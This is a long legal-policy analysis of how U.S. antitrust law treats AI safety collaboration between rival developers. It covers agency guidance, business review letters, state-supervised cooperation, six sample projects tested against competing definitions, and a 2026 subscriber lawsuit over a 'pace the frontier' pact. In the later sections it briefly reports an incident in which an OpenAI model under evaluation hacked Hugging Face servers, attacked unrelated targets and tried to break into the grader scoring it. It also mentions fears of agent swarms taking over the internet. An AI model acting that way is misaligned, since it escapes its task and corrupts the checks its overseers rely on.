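The Schiff–Banks bill, the Forum's topic lists and the capability exclusions all rest on the idea that safety research needs a written definition. Many antitrust lawyers doubt that it does, because enforcers and courts can already judge a collaboration by its effects. Some critics of the AI industry oppose a special rule because they expect companies to shape it to suit themselves, and they want public authorities to decide what safety requires.

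### Judging each collaboration by its effects

A U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel mostly opposed an exemption in November 2026. The panel includes senior enforcers from seven administrations, and the Chamber published their answers without names. One expert saw "little reason to clutter the law with bespoke exceptions", but accepted that fear of lawsuits may deter some useful projects. Another doubted that Congress would produce a coherent law. A third pointed out that agencies can amend or withdraw outdated guidance more easily than Congress can fix a statute.

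These answers are better evidence about pauses than about joint research, because the Chamber asked about rivals who agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. An expert could reject an exemption for such agreements and still accept one for exchanging jailbreaks.

One of the panel's warnings does apply to research and standards. An expert recalled that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". A well-known example is *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). Makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a model electrical code and presented it as a fire hazard. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against a proposal to allow plastic. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The largest of these makers claimed immunity from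 antitrust law, and the Supreme Court rejected the claim.

Under the rule of reason, courts also would not have to separate safety research from other research, which the other approaches have trouble doing. In the instruction-following project, a court would first ask whether the two companies had weakened competition, for example by giving up their separate research or revealing their release plans. If they had, the companies could respond that customers got a better product sooner. Under an exemption, the case could instead depend on whether the training method was mainly a safety measure, so companies would have good reason to put their effort into getting it classified as one.

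Without a special definition, nobody knows whether joint research is lawful until a court rules on it. Most people who oppose an exemption therefore still want the antitrust agencies to explain in advance how they would judge such work.

### The search for new guidelines

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their collaboration guidelines in December 2024, partly because, they said, the guidelines did not address rapidly changing technologies such as AI. FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented, partly because the agencies offered no replacement. On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened a joint inquiry and asked the public whether they should issue new guidance. The Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance in November 2026, and neither agency appears to have issued any by early December.

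In July, several experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel said they wanted safe harbors back. One explained that lawyers find it "very helpful in counseling clients to have bright lines to cite". Another would settle for general standards on information sharing, without fixed numbers of competitors or rules on how old the data must be.

The most detailed plan for AI comes from a former general counsel of the FTC. Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, proposes that the agencies ordinarily leave a research venture alone if it meets four conditions:

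- it is aimed at legitimate research or at development before commercial release;
- any restrictions on the members are reasonably necessary to the project;
- the members remain free to compete with their own products;
- firewalls or other safeguards cover any exchange of sensitive information unrelated to the project.

The instruction-following project could meet all four, as long as each company decided for itself how to use the results. Like the NCRPA, Abbott's plan would protect joint research on making models write better software, on the same terms.

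Abbott's main argument is that if enforcers wrongly block a useful venture, the product or standard it would have produced may never appear, and nobody will notice its absence. He also thinks current market shares are a poor guide in a field that changes so fast, so he would rely on them less than the old 20% safety zone did. This part of his plan is the most doubtful when applied to frontier developers. If most of the few leading companies joined the same venture, there might be few others left to compete with them in research, however the market developed later.

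The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) wants the agencies to put its proposed safe harbor for AI safety and security in their guidelines instead of a statute. As a smaller step, it suggests updating the agencies' 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information. The agencies kept that statement when they withdrew the guidelines, but it deals with technical data such as threat signatures and network addresses. It doesn't adequately cover jailbreaks or poisoned training data, which the Forum's members already exchange information about.

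The institute's comment also cites Project Glasswing as an example of how unclear the law is. In that project, Anthropic gave Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others a preview of its Mythos model for defensive security work. Few projects have a more obvious protective aim, yet the antitrust scholar Madhavi Singh argued that the coalition risked violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

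Guidance would still need some definition. One of Abbott's safe harbors is for standards work directed at "objective technical and safety goals", and somebody would have to decide which goals qualify. The Competitive Enterprise Institute borrows a definition of safety as whether a system will behave as intended, which would cover almost any product defect. But a badly drafted definition does less damage in guidelines than in a statute, because agencies can correct it without a vote in Congress and a company that falls outside it is still judged under the ordinary rule of reason.

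### Letters about a single project

A business review letter covers one proposal. Companies describe their plan to the Justice Department in writing and must disclose everything relevant. The department then states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, or declines to give a view. It normally publishes the request and the answer, except for confidential business information. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions.

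The Justice Department has used these letters for work much like AI safety cooperation. In October 2014 it told CyberPoint, a security company, that it did not intend to challenge a platform on which members would share reports of cyberattacks. In July 2020 it gave a similar answer to six drug companies, including Eli Lilly, Amgen and AstraZeneca, which wanted to share information about their factories to speed up production of COVID-19 antibody treatments and promised not to exchange prices.

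The process also doesn't have to take months. In March 2020, during the pandemic, the two agencies promised to answer requests about public health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. They could make the same promise for AI safety without a new law. They would only have to define which requests qualify for faster answers, and a mistake in that definition would delay a company but not expose it to damages.

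Letters work better for projects that companies can describe in advance. Two companies could easily describe a planned exchange of biological weapons tests, including who would see the results, but not a flaw that no one has discovered yet. The department also reviews only proposed conduct, so the Forum's members could not use a letter to confirm that their existing exchanges are lawful. They could ask about a new activity, such as working together to counter distillation, which they have so far avoided discussing.

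### The reply about private lawsuits

Supporters of an exemption reply that agency guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, as Felstead and the Just Security article both note. A judge might find the agencies' reasoning persuasive but would be free to disagree.

This reply is stronger for some projects than for others. A private plaintiff has to show a loss caused by weaker competition. If OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged a list of jailbreaks and each fixed its own model, it is hard to see how any customer would have paid more. If the companies agreed on a safeguard and delayed their products until both had installed it, customers could claim a loss for the months they spent without the better model.

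Companies can also combine a letter with an NCRPA filing. The letter would make a government suit unlikely, and the filing would limit private plaintiffs to recovering their actual losses. For a genuine research project, the main remaining burden would be the cost of defending a lawsuit, which a large developer can afford more easily than a startup. The combination would not protect an agreement to delay releases.

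### Why both sides cite the engineers' case

Lawyers on both sides of this argument rely on *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The Justice Department sued in 1972, and the society argued in its defense that price competition would make buildings less safe.

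The trial judge made no finding on whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that he didn't need to. Under the rule of reason, a court does not ask whether competition is good for the public, because Congress settled that when it passed the Sherman Act. The Court added that an exception for dangerous products would leave little of the act, since cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if badly made.

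Opponents of special treatment conclude from this that safety does not excuse rivals who stop competing. One member of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel also warned that if agencies accepted safety as a justification, companies would soon ask them to accept other social goals too.

Supporters of an exemption can point to another passage in the same opinion. The Court wrote that an industry with special characteristics that make competition harmful should take that argument to Congress, which can exempt it. On this reading, developers need a statute because courts have said they will not make the exception themselves.

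Both readings are sound, but the case threatens joint research less than either side sometimes implies. The engineers had agreed not to compete on price, whereas two companies that build a test for biological weapons skills together have not agreed to stop competing on anything. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must first prove harm to competition, and if there is none, the companies don't have to justify the project.

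The engineers' case matters most for work that protects the public and also restricts rivals. Suppose the leading developers agreed that all their models would refuse a broad class of questions about viruses. This could prevent a catastrophe, but most of the people who benefited would not be customers, and biologists who wanted a less restricted model could not get one from any of these companies. Under the engineers' case, the companies could probably not defend the agreement by arguing that the lives saved outweigh the lost choice. A court would count a better product in their favor but might not count a lower risk of a pandemic. People who want to leave the law unchanged have to accept that result or rely on the government to require the safeguard.

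### What enforcers said in the autumn of 2026

Guidance helps only if the agencies are willing to make it useful, and their leaders have sounded wary. On September 15, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson called this his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the week before for permission to coordinate a slowdown with rivals.

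Ferguson reasoned that regulations make it harder for new companies to enter the market, and that an exemption would then let the established ones stop competing with each other. Sharing safety tests would raise less concern about this if the companies also published the tests for newcomers to use.

A top US official was more open, saying in mid-September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. By October, the Trump administration clearly opposed a broad exemption for a slowdown, calling the request "moat-digging", but it had not taken a comparable position against joint research.

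Asking the FTC for advice may also be awkward. News emerged on September 30 that the agency would investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over possible harm to consumers (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). A company under investigation will think carefully before giving the same agency a full account of its safety problems, though it could ask the Justice Department instead.

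Teresa Ribera, the European Commission vice-president responsible for competition policy, argued in September that competition in AI reduces risk. She has also said that the EU must keep its rules for large technology companies and AI even if they cause conflict with other countries, according to RTP's *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA* (2026).

In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of using a joint program on pollution controls to avoid competing over them. It said they had agreed to share the patents and had delayed installing the devices. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. If one carmaker had developed a cleaner engine alone, the others would have been under pressure to match it. AI developers who did all their safety research together could remove the same competitive pressure to make their products safer,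 even if every project had a real safety purpose.

Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has put more weight on coordination, saying in September that the EU would convene AI companies to discuss how public authorities could help them "pace the frontier" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). The companies would still need to be careful about what they agreed there, because under EU law, encouragement from officials does not excuse an agreement between competitors. They have a defense only if the law requires the conduct or leaves them no room to compete.

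### Leaving the definition to public authority

Many critics object more to who would write a definition than to its wording. Hanley and Rao call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and offer a way to structure safety talks until there is "real leadership" in Washington. Former FTC chair Lina Khan called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and wants Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

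Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, gives the fullest version of this argument in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She observes that AI companies have asked for an antitrust exemption, a regulator of their own and a ban on state AI laws, all on the grounds that AI is too dangerous for ordinary law. In her view, the danger is a reason to apply ordinary law more strictly. She argues that the threat of lawsuits makes investors reluctant to fund products that could kill people, and that it has helped make cars and drugs safer.

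Teachout argues that companies don't need to collude to share safety information, and that collusion would weaken liability law. She doesn't spell out every step, but this could happen in negligence cases, where courts often compare a company's precautions with those of the rest of its industry. If all the leading developers had agreed on the same weak test, each could cite the others as evidence that it had been careful. Courts don't have to accept that defense, but it often helps.

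Relying on liability would require no definition of safety research. Courts and legislatures would decide how safe a product must be, and companies would do whatever research they needed to meet that standard. But liability is a weaker deterrent against the largest harms, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, its developer would go bankrupt before it had compensated the victims. Liability also gives a company little reason to help fix a rival's model, which is one of the main reasons for working together.

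Teachout also wants many enforcers, including state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, so that companies cannot escape the law by winning over one federal agency. An antitrust exemption would weaken that protection by stopping private plaintiffs, and probably many states, from suing.

### Cooperation under state supervision

*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that states can already let AI companies coordinate on safety without violating federal antitrust law. Courts have recognized a power of this kind since *Parker v. Brown* (1943), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California program that kept raisins off the market to support their price. Nearly all the raisins were sold in other states, but the Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to a policy the state had adopted as its own.

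Private companies can claim state-action immunity from antitrust law only if they pass two tests that the Supreme Court set out in 1980. The state must clearly express a policy of replacing competition, and it must actively supervise the companies, which means that state officials review the substance of their decisions and can veto or change them. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a state board had told people who were not dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. The board had no immunity because practicing dentists controlled it and the state did not supervise it. If a state simply let the Frontier Model Forum decide which projects were about safety, the companies involved would probably lack immunity too.

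| Approach | Who judges the project, and when | Can private plaintiffs still sue under federal antitrust law? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of reason alone | A court, after someone sues | Yes |
| Agency guidelines | The companies' own lawyers, before the project starts | Yes |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department, before the project starts | Yes |
| State authorization | State officials, before and during the project | They would lose if the state's policy is clear and its supervision is active |

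State authorization would therefore protect companies from private federal lawsuits, which guidance does not prevent. Supervision would also help with projects whose results nobody can predict. Officials could let two companies begin the instruction-following project by exchanging attacks and test results, and decide later whether they could share the full training method. They could stop the exchange if early experiments made the models much more capable in general. A statute with a fixed definition would leave that judgment to a court years later.

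The state would still have to describe the cooperation it wanted to allow. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that a general grant of powers does not show that a state meant to displace competition, so a law that merely encouraged companies to work together on safety might not be enough. But the description could be fairly broad, because officials would apply it to each project.

The supervisors would need to understand frontier AI well enough to challenge the companies' own experts, and few states employ such people. The new office in New York's financial regulator is one place that might employ them. Developers could also look for the most lenient state to supervise them. Teachout also trusts the states, but she wants them to act as additional enforcers, which is nearly the opposite of granting immunity.

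One state's permission would not bind the others. Texas could still sue under its own antitrust law over a project that California had approved, and so could customers in many other states. Congress could also override the state's law. The June 2026 draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act includes a bar on state laws that might well cover one letting developers train models together under state supervision.

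## Six sample projects tested against the definitions

Officials who supervise a joint project can watch it develop and change their minds about it. A written definition has to sort projects in advance, so the best way to find out whether it keeps out capability-enhancing work is to apply it to some. Two frontier developers might plausibly want to do any of these six things together:

- build a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, as a separate program that checks what users type and what the model answers;
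- build a translation tool that turns a model's internal activity into text that people can read;
- collect a preference dataset, in which people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one, and train their models on the choices (some requests are dangerous, others ordinary);
- write a cyber test of whether a model can break into computer networks, alone or with a human hacker;
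- do research that reduces false statements, such as wrong dates and invented court cases;
- agree to delay the release of any model that gives expert help with biological weapons until both companies have the filter in place.

The definitions in the Schiff–Banks bill and the NCRPA, the joint-research law, can be used as written. Three other texts need some adapting because they weren't written as antitrust rules.

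The "Our scope" section of the Frontier Model Forum's mission page defines frontier models, not research, so the test for the Forum is whether a project fits the risks it names or the kinds of information its members share. The test for California's SB 53 is whether a project would be allowed if Congress let rivals work together to assess or mitigate a catastrophic risk as that law defines it. The test for capability gains is whether a project would be allowed under a hypothetical rule that permits joint safety work unless it makes models more capable in general. Such a rule would turn the more cautious advice of Hendrycks and Mazeika into law.

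The readings in the table are analysis, and a court could disagree with any of them. "Inside" also means different things in different columns. Under the bill, a project inside the definition gets an exemption if the companies can prove their good faith and purpose. Under the NCRPA, it gets only rule-of-reason review and, after a filing, a limit on damages.

| Project | Schiff–Banks bill | NCRPA | Forum's scope | SB 53 as a boundary | No general capability gains |
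|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons filter | Inside: "biological" weapon | Inside: "testing of models, prototypes" | Inside: "biological" threats | Inside: "expert-level assistance" with a weapon | Inside: the model itself does not change |
| Translation tool | Inside, if built for oversight: "monitor" | Inside: "systematic study" | Disputable: "model autonomy" is the nearest topic | Disputable: "foreseeable and material risk" of evading control | Disputable: depends on what the companies do with the findings |
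| Preference dataset | Disputable: "exclusive purpose" | Inside: "collection, exchange, and analysis" | Disputable: only the comparisons on dangerous requests relate to "jailbreaks" | Disputable: covers only the comparisons on dangerous requests | Outside: ordinary preferences favor more capable models |
| Cyber test | Inside: "offensive cyber weapon" | Inside: "experimentation" | Inside: "offensive cybersecurity attacks" | Disputable: "no meaningful human oversight" | Inside, unless the companies train on it |
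| Research on false statements | Outside: no listed risk covers ordinary errors | Inside: "experimentation" | Disputable: "intended functionality" | Outside: no route to mass harm | Disputable: accuracy is a general capability, honesty is not |
| Delayed release | Inside, after notice: "delaying or otherwise limiting the release" | Outside: restricts "distribution, or provision" of a product | Outside: covers information, not release dates | Inside: the risk can come from "deployment" | Inside: no model improves |

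Only the filter falls within all five definitions. Eight of the nine disputable results concern the translation tool, the preference dataset and the research on false statements. These are also the three projects most likely to improve a product.

### The filter and the cyber test

The filter is the easiest case because it works outside the model and cannot make the model better at anything else. It is also close to what the bill's sponsors had in mind. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) names "threat assessments, testing, or safeguards" as the work that legal uncertainty discourages.

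Even this project has a small problem under SB 53. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form, so blocking facts from an ordinary microbiology textbook does not count as reducing that risk. A useful filter will probably block some of those facts anyway, because it has to judge a conversation as a whole.

If the companies built the filter together and also agreed to run it on every model they sold, they would be limiting how customers could use those models. The bill would probably require them to notify the Justice Department of that agreement in advance, as it would for a delay. The agreement would probably also fall outside the NCRPA's definition of a joint venture, because it restricts how the companies provide their own products. The companies could avoid both problems by sharing the filter and deciding separately whether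 to install it.

The cyber test is nearly as easy to classify. The Forum's founding announcement, reprinted as *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum*, promised a public library of evaluations. The bill covers "evaluating" and "testing" a risk, and measuring a model's hacking skill does not increase that skill. A developer could still train its model on the test exercises, so even a rule against capability gains would need a condition that nobody trains on them.

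SB 53 would cover the half of the test in which the model attacks a network by itself, but probably not the half that measures how much the model helps a human hacker, because the human supervises the attack. The companies would want to run both halves with the same equipment and staff, so it would be odd for the law to protect only one.

### The translation tool and research on false statements

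A tool that turns a model's internal activity into text could show that the model is hiding something from its developer. The bill covers the risk that AI will reduce people's ability to "monitor" it, so a tool built for monitoring should qualify. The Frontier Model Forum's position is less clear. Its founders named this kind of research as one of their areas, but a general tool for reading models fits none of the three categories of information in the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

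Engineers could also use the tool to find out why a model keeps failing at a long programming task, and then fix the problem. The NSF grant call for safe AI excluded projects that only improve standard performance, but it treated both uses of the tool as potentially part of safety. In the same sentence, it asked for ways to interpret a model's "internal logic" to find unexpected behavior and for ways to improve performance by adapting that logic. Under a rule against capability gains, two companies could probably share the tool but not the improvements they made with it.

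A rule based on Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to work on honesty and calibration, not accuracy, would split research on false statements. Rivals could jointly study why models sound certain when they are guessing, but could not work together on giving models more knowledge. The NSF call fits this split fairly well, since it counts "reporting unjustified confidence levels" in unfamiliar situations as a safety failure.

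The bill leaves out most of this research for another reason. A wrong date is not one of its six risks. If the companies studied models that lie to their developers about their own actions, the bill would cover the study as research on "deceptive" activity that weakens oversight. SB 53 would cover that study too, if the lies helped a model evade control. It could also cover research on false statements used in fraud. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, includes "theft by false pretense" in theft. A model that ran a fraud by itself and took more than $1 billion in a single incident would qualify, but few researchers who work on false statements have such a case in mind.

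Neither the bill nor SB 53 excludes joint work that makes models more capable. The bill mentions improved capabilities only as a danger, when AI improves them autonomously and creates a substantial risk of another listed harm. Both texts leave out research on ordinary errors because the harm is too small or of the wrong kind, but a project that improves models just as much can still qualify if it concerns a more serious danger. For example, two companies could study why models make mistakes when helping to run a power grid. The bill covers AI that disrupts critical infrastructure, and the methods that reduced those mistakes might well reduce mistakes in everything else the models do.

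The Frontier Model Forum's wording could support either answer. Its categories cover flaws in a model's "intended functionality", which include inventing court cases, but the Forum focuses on significant risks to public safety, and invented cases rarely pose one. The Forum is also inconsistent about whether the information shared about capabilities must concern dangerous ones. The announcement of its sharing agreement refers at the start to "capability advances", which is broader than the "capabilities of concern" in its list of categories.

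The NCRPA covers all of this research, as Congress intended. In findings from 1993, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2022), Congress called "technological innovation and its profitable commercialization" critical to raising living standards. A joint project that makes models more accurate and easier to sell closely fits the act's purpose.

### The delayed release

The agreement to delay a release is the most dangerous of the six for competition, and three of the five texts would allow it.

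The bill does so deliberately, as long as the companies give notice and can later prove their purpose. A plaintiff would point out that each company could keep selling its existing model without worrying that the other would overtake it. The companies could answer that the delay ends as soon as both have the filter, which is good evidence that they care about the filter. An agreement without that end point would be harder to defend.

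The SB 53 rule would allow the delay because, under California's definition, a catastrophic risk can come from a developer's "deployment" of a model, and holding the model back mitigates that risk. The rule against capability gains would also allow the delay, since withholding a model does not make it more capable. Drafters could exclude delays from either rule by permitting only joint "research", but neither definition uses that word, and they would have to define it.

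The NCRPA excludes agreements on how the companies provide their products, whatever the reason. The Forum's published categories cover only information. Its members could tell each other that a new model gives expert help with biological weapons, but the categories don't cover an agreement on what to do next.

This project is also the closest to current politics, because Law360 reported a request for a broad exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel mostly opposed an exemption, but one expert on it thought "any explicit coordination" needed an exemption or guidance to avoid a slippery slope.

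### The preference dataset in staff-weeks

The preference dataset resembles the instruction-following project, except that at least some of the work can be counted. Suppose ten people work on it for ten weeks, or 100 staff-weeks. Most collect comparisons on dangerous requests and on whether a model accepts human oversight. The rest collect comparisons for general product quality, such as which of two summaries is clearer.

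Under the bill, the work has an "exclusive purpose" if no more than "an insubstantial part of the relevant action" is for something else. If 5 of the 100 staff-weeks serve general quality, the companies would probably pass, though this is not certain. Courts apply a similar test in charity law, but the only figure there comes from a 1955 decision about less than 5% of a group's time. With 20 staff-weeks, the companies would probably fail, since a fifth of a project is hard to call insubstantial. With 40, they would almost certainly fail.

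This assumes the "relevant action" is the whole project. The table shows what happens if a court divides the work by type, or treats it as part of a larger program with another 900 staff-weeks spent entirely on covered risks.

| Staff-weeks on general quality | The project is one action | Each type of comparison is a separate action | A 1,000-staff-week program is one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5%: probably protected | 95 protected, 5 not | 0.5%: very probably protected |
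| 20 | 20%: probably not protected | 80 protected, 20 not | 2%: probably protected |
| 40 | 40%: almost certainly not protected | 60 protected, 40 not | 4%: probably protected |

The companies could therefore lose all, some or none of their protection because of the same 40 staff-weeks of product work. If the limit were 5%, they could stay within it by putting those 40 staff-weeks in a program of at least 800 staff-weeks. Companies with a little product work would want the whole project to count as the action, while companies with a lot would want to split the project up or make it part of something larger. They could wait until someone sued before choosing which to argue.

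The U.S. Senate text gives a few hints about what counts as a single action. Its sharing provision protects companies that "provide or exchange information or assistance", so the most literal reading is that each exchange is an action. Under that reading, a file of comparisons on dangerous requests would pass, and one on clear writing would fail. But assistance includes "personnel", and lending ten people for ten weeks looks more like one action than hundreds.

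The clause on the burden of proof refers to "the entity's actions", which suggests that a court might judge each company separately. Suppose one company contributed 60 staff-weeks of comparisons on dangerous requests and its partner contributed 40 on general quality. A court that judged each company by its own contribution would find that the first had done no product work and that its partner had done only product work.

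Dividing the project by date could be worse for the companies. Ten people do 10 staff-weeks of work each calendar week. If all 5 staff-weeks of product work fell in the same calendar week, they would make up half of that week's work, and that week could lose protection even though the whole project passed. If 20 staff-weeks of product work were spread evenly, every week would be 20% product work, and dividing the project by date would not help anyone.

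The bill also does not specify what to measure, so a plaintiff would count comparisons while the companies would count hours. The results would differ because comparisons on dangerous requests need experts and take longer. Suppose a staff-week produces 200 of them, or 1,000 ordinary ones. If 5 of the project's 100 staff-weeks went to product work, the dataset would contain 19,000 comparisons on dangerous requests and oversight and 5,000 on general quality, so 21% of it would serve the product. With 20 staff-weeks of product work the share would be 56%, and with 40 it would be 77%.

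Some of what the companies call safety work might also fall outside the bill's purpose. Rudeness is not a covered risk, so if they spent 10 of the remaining staff-weeks teaching models not to insult people, those 10 would count as "other purposes" too. A project with 20 staff-weeks of product work would then have 30 for other purposes.

Many comparisons would serve both safety and product development. If a person prefers an answer because it is honest about its limits and easy to read, that choice helps with both, and the time spent on it can't be divided between them. A court would have to return to the companies' motives for wanting the comparison.

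### When a company later uses the data in a product

Suppose one of the companies uses the dataset as planned, to train its model to refuse dangerous requests and accept correction. Six months later, its product team finds the dataset and uses all of it to make the company's chatbot more pleasant.

Training a commercial model to refuse dangerous requests should be acceptable, because the bill protects work that mitigates a risk and a safeguard is of little use if no released model has it. The second use is a problem because it has nothing to do with a covered risk.

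The company's protection would then depend largely on whether it had the "reasonable internal controls" that the bill requires of recipients. If it had restricted access to the files and the product team broke the rules, the company could argue that its controls were reasonable even though they failed. If anyone in the company could open the files, it would probably lose its protection. The bill sets no time limit on which later uses count, so a court might decide that the company was never entitled to the exemption for receiving the data.

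Even after losing the exemption, the company would be liable only if a plaintiff proved a violation of ordinary antitrust law. For a shared dataset, that would normally mean proving harm to competition under the rule of reason.

The bill protects a company that only supplied data in good faith, but each company in a shared dataset both supplies and receives data, so each needs its own controls. A plaintiff could also cite the misuse against both companies as evidence that the dataset was a product project from the start.

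Deleting the files afterward would not remove what the chatbot had learned from them, and retraining a frontier model is expensive. The companies would therefore do better to keep the two types of comparison in separate files from the beginning and record who opens each.

The companies could put the two sets of comparisons under separate agreements. The comparisons on dangerous requests would rely on the bill, if it passes. The ordinary ones could go into a research venture under the NCRPA, which doesn't require a safety purpose or limit how each company uses the results. The companies would have less protection for that part, but product research would not put the rest at risk.

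However, the NCRPA's definition of a joint venture excludes agreements to "restrict or require the sale, licensing, or sharing" of developments from outside the venture, except where the companies need such terms to prevent misappropriation. If the contract required both companies to share preference data they already had, a plaintiff could argue that the exclusion applied. Collecting new data together would avoid this problem.

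The number of staff-weeks would not matter under a rule against general capability gains, because five staff-weeks of very good comparisons could improve a model more than 40 staff-weeks of poor ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who are wary of training on ordinary preferences, suggest modeling lasting human values instead, including goods such as knowledge and friendship. A dataset about those values would be more likely to satisfy the rule, but it would be less help to a company in selling its model.

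### Aims, subjects, conduct and results

The five texts disagree about these projects largely because they depend on different facts.

| Text | Companies' aims | Subject of the work | Conduct | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff–Banks bill | Yes | Yes, six risks | Yes, including notice of delays and controls on use | Only the effect on covered risks, and only if the government seeks an injunction |
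| NCRPA | No | No | Yes | Effects on competition, once someone sues |
| Forum's scope | Partly, through limits on how members use information | Yes | Little that is public | No |
| SB 53 as a boundary | Partly, since the work must be meant to assess or mitigate a risk | Yes, three routes to mass harm | No | No |
| No general capability gains | No | Only that it is safety work | No | Yes, the effect on general capabilities |

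None of the existing texts includes a test for whether joint research has made models more capable in general. The preference dataset could qualify under the bill, the Forum's scope and the SB 53 rule if the companies described it well, and the NCRPA covers it even if they don't describe its safety value. The bill does the most to exclude such work, but it tests the companies' purpose, so it works best against companies that put a commercial purpose in writing.

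The bill's test of results is narrow because it allows an injunction only against projects likely to increase the covered risks. The cyber test could be one of them. Just Security mentions a recent incident in which an OpenAI model that the company was evaluating hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If two companies ran tests like that together without better containment, the government could argue that running the tests was more dangerous than going without the results. It could hardly argue this about a dataset that taught a chatbot to write clearer summaries, even if the dataset greatly reduced competition between the two companies.

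A project's subject is easier to check than its aim or results, but a rule based on subject can change in coverage without any decision about antitrust. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. If the legislature raised the computing threshold, a rule that followed California's definition would stop covering joint work on some models even though they were no less dangerous than before.

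The delay differs from the other five projects in conduct. A rule based on SB 53 or on capability gains would need to add a provision on conduct, and the NCRPA's exclusions for agreements on production and sales would be a reasonable place to start.

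## Disputes over what counts as safety or research

Congress has not passed the Schiff–Banks bill, so no court has interpreted it. Companies, regulators and customers have already fought over safety agreements and research exemptions elsewhere, but the meaning of "safety" or "research" has decided fewer of those disputes than one might expect. For example, the subscribers who filed a class action against four AI companies in September 2026 do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

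### Amodei's proposal and the replies

The lawsuit grew out of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on September 12, 2026. Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which had made progress much faster since about that summer. Second, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the "grader" that was scoring their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

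He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate on "common safety standards as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

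The second step combines two very different things, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Companies can often write a safety standard together without much antitrust risk, but a limit on the rate of progress restricts how fast rivals improve their products. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wanted the US government to mediate the talks or at least allow them, and to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

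The four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within a span of nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed publicly.

Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to start. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) described this as work on safety, while the plaintiffs describe the same contacts as part of an illegal agreement.

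### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* live in Florida and California and want to represent paying subscribers across the country, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They allege that the companies violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which makes a subscription worth less. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

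The plaintiffs' evidence is almost all public. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, found no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes in the complaint. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance, and call the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked for government help with a global slowdown of automated AI development.

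The complaint also includes Amodei's remark about a waiver. The plaintiffs argue that asking for permission showed that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without it showed intent. No waiver exists, and no agency ordered the companies to slow down.

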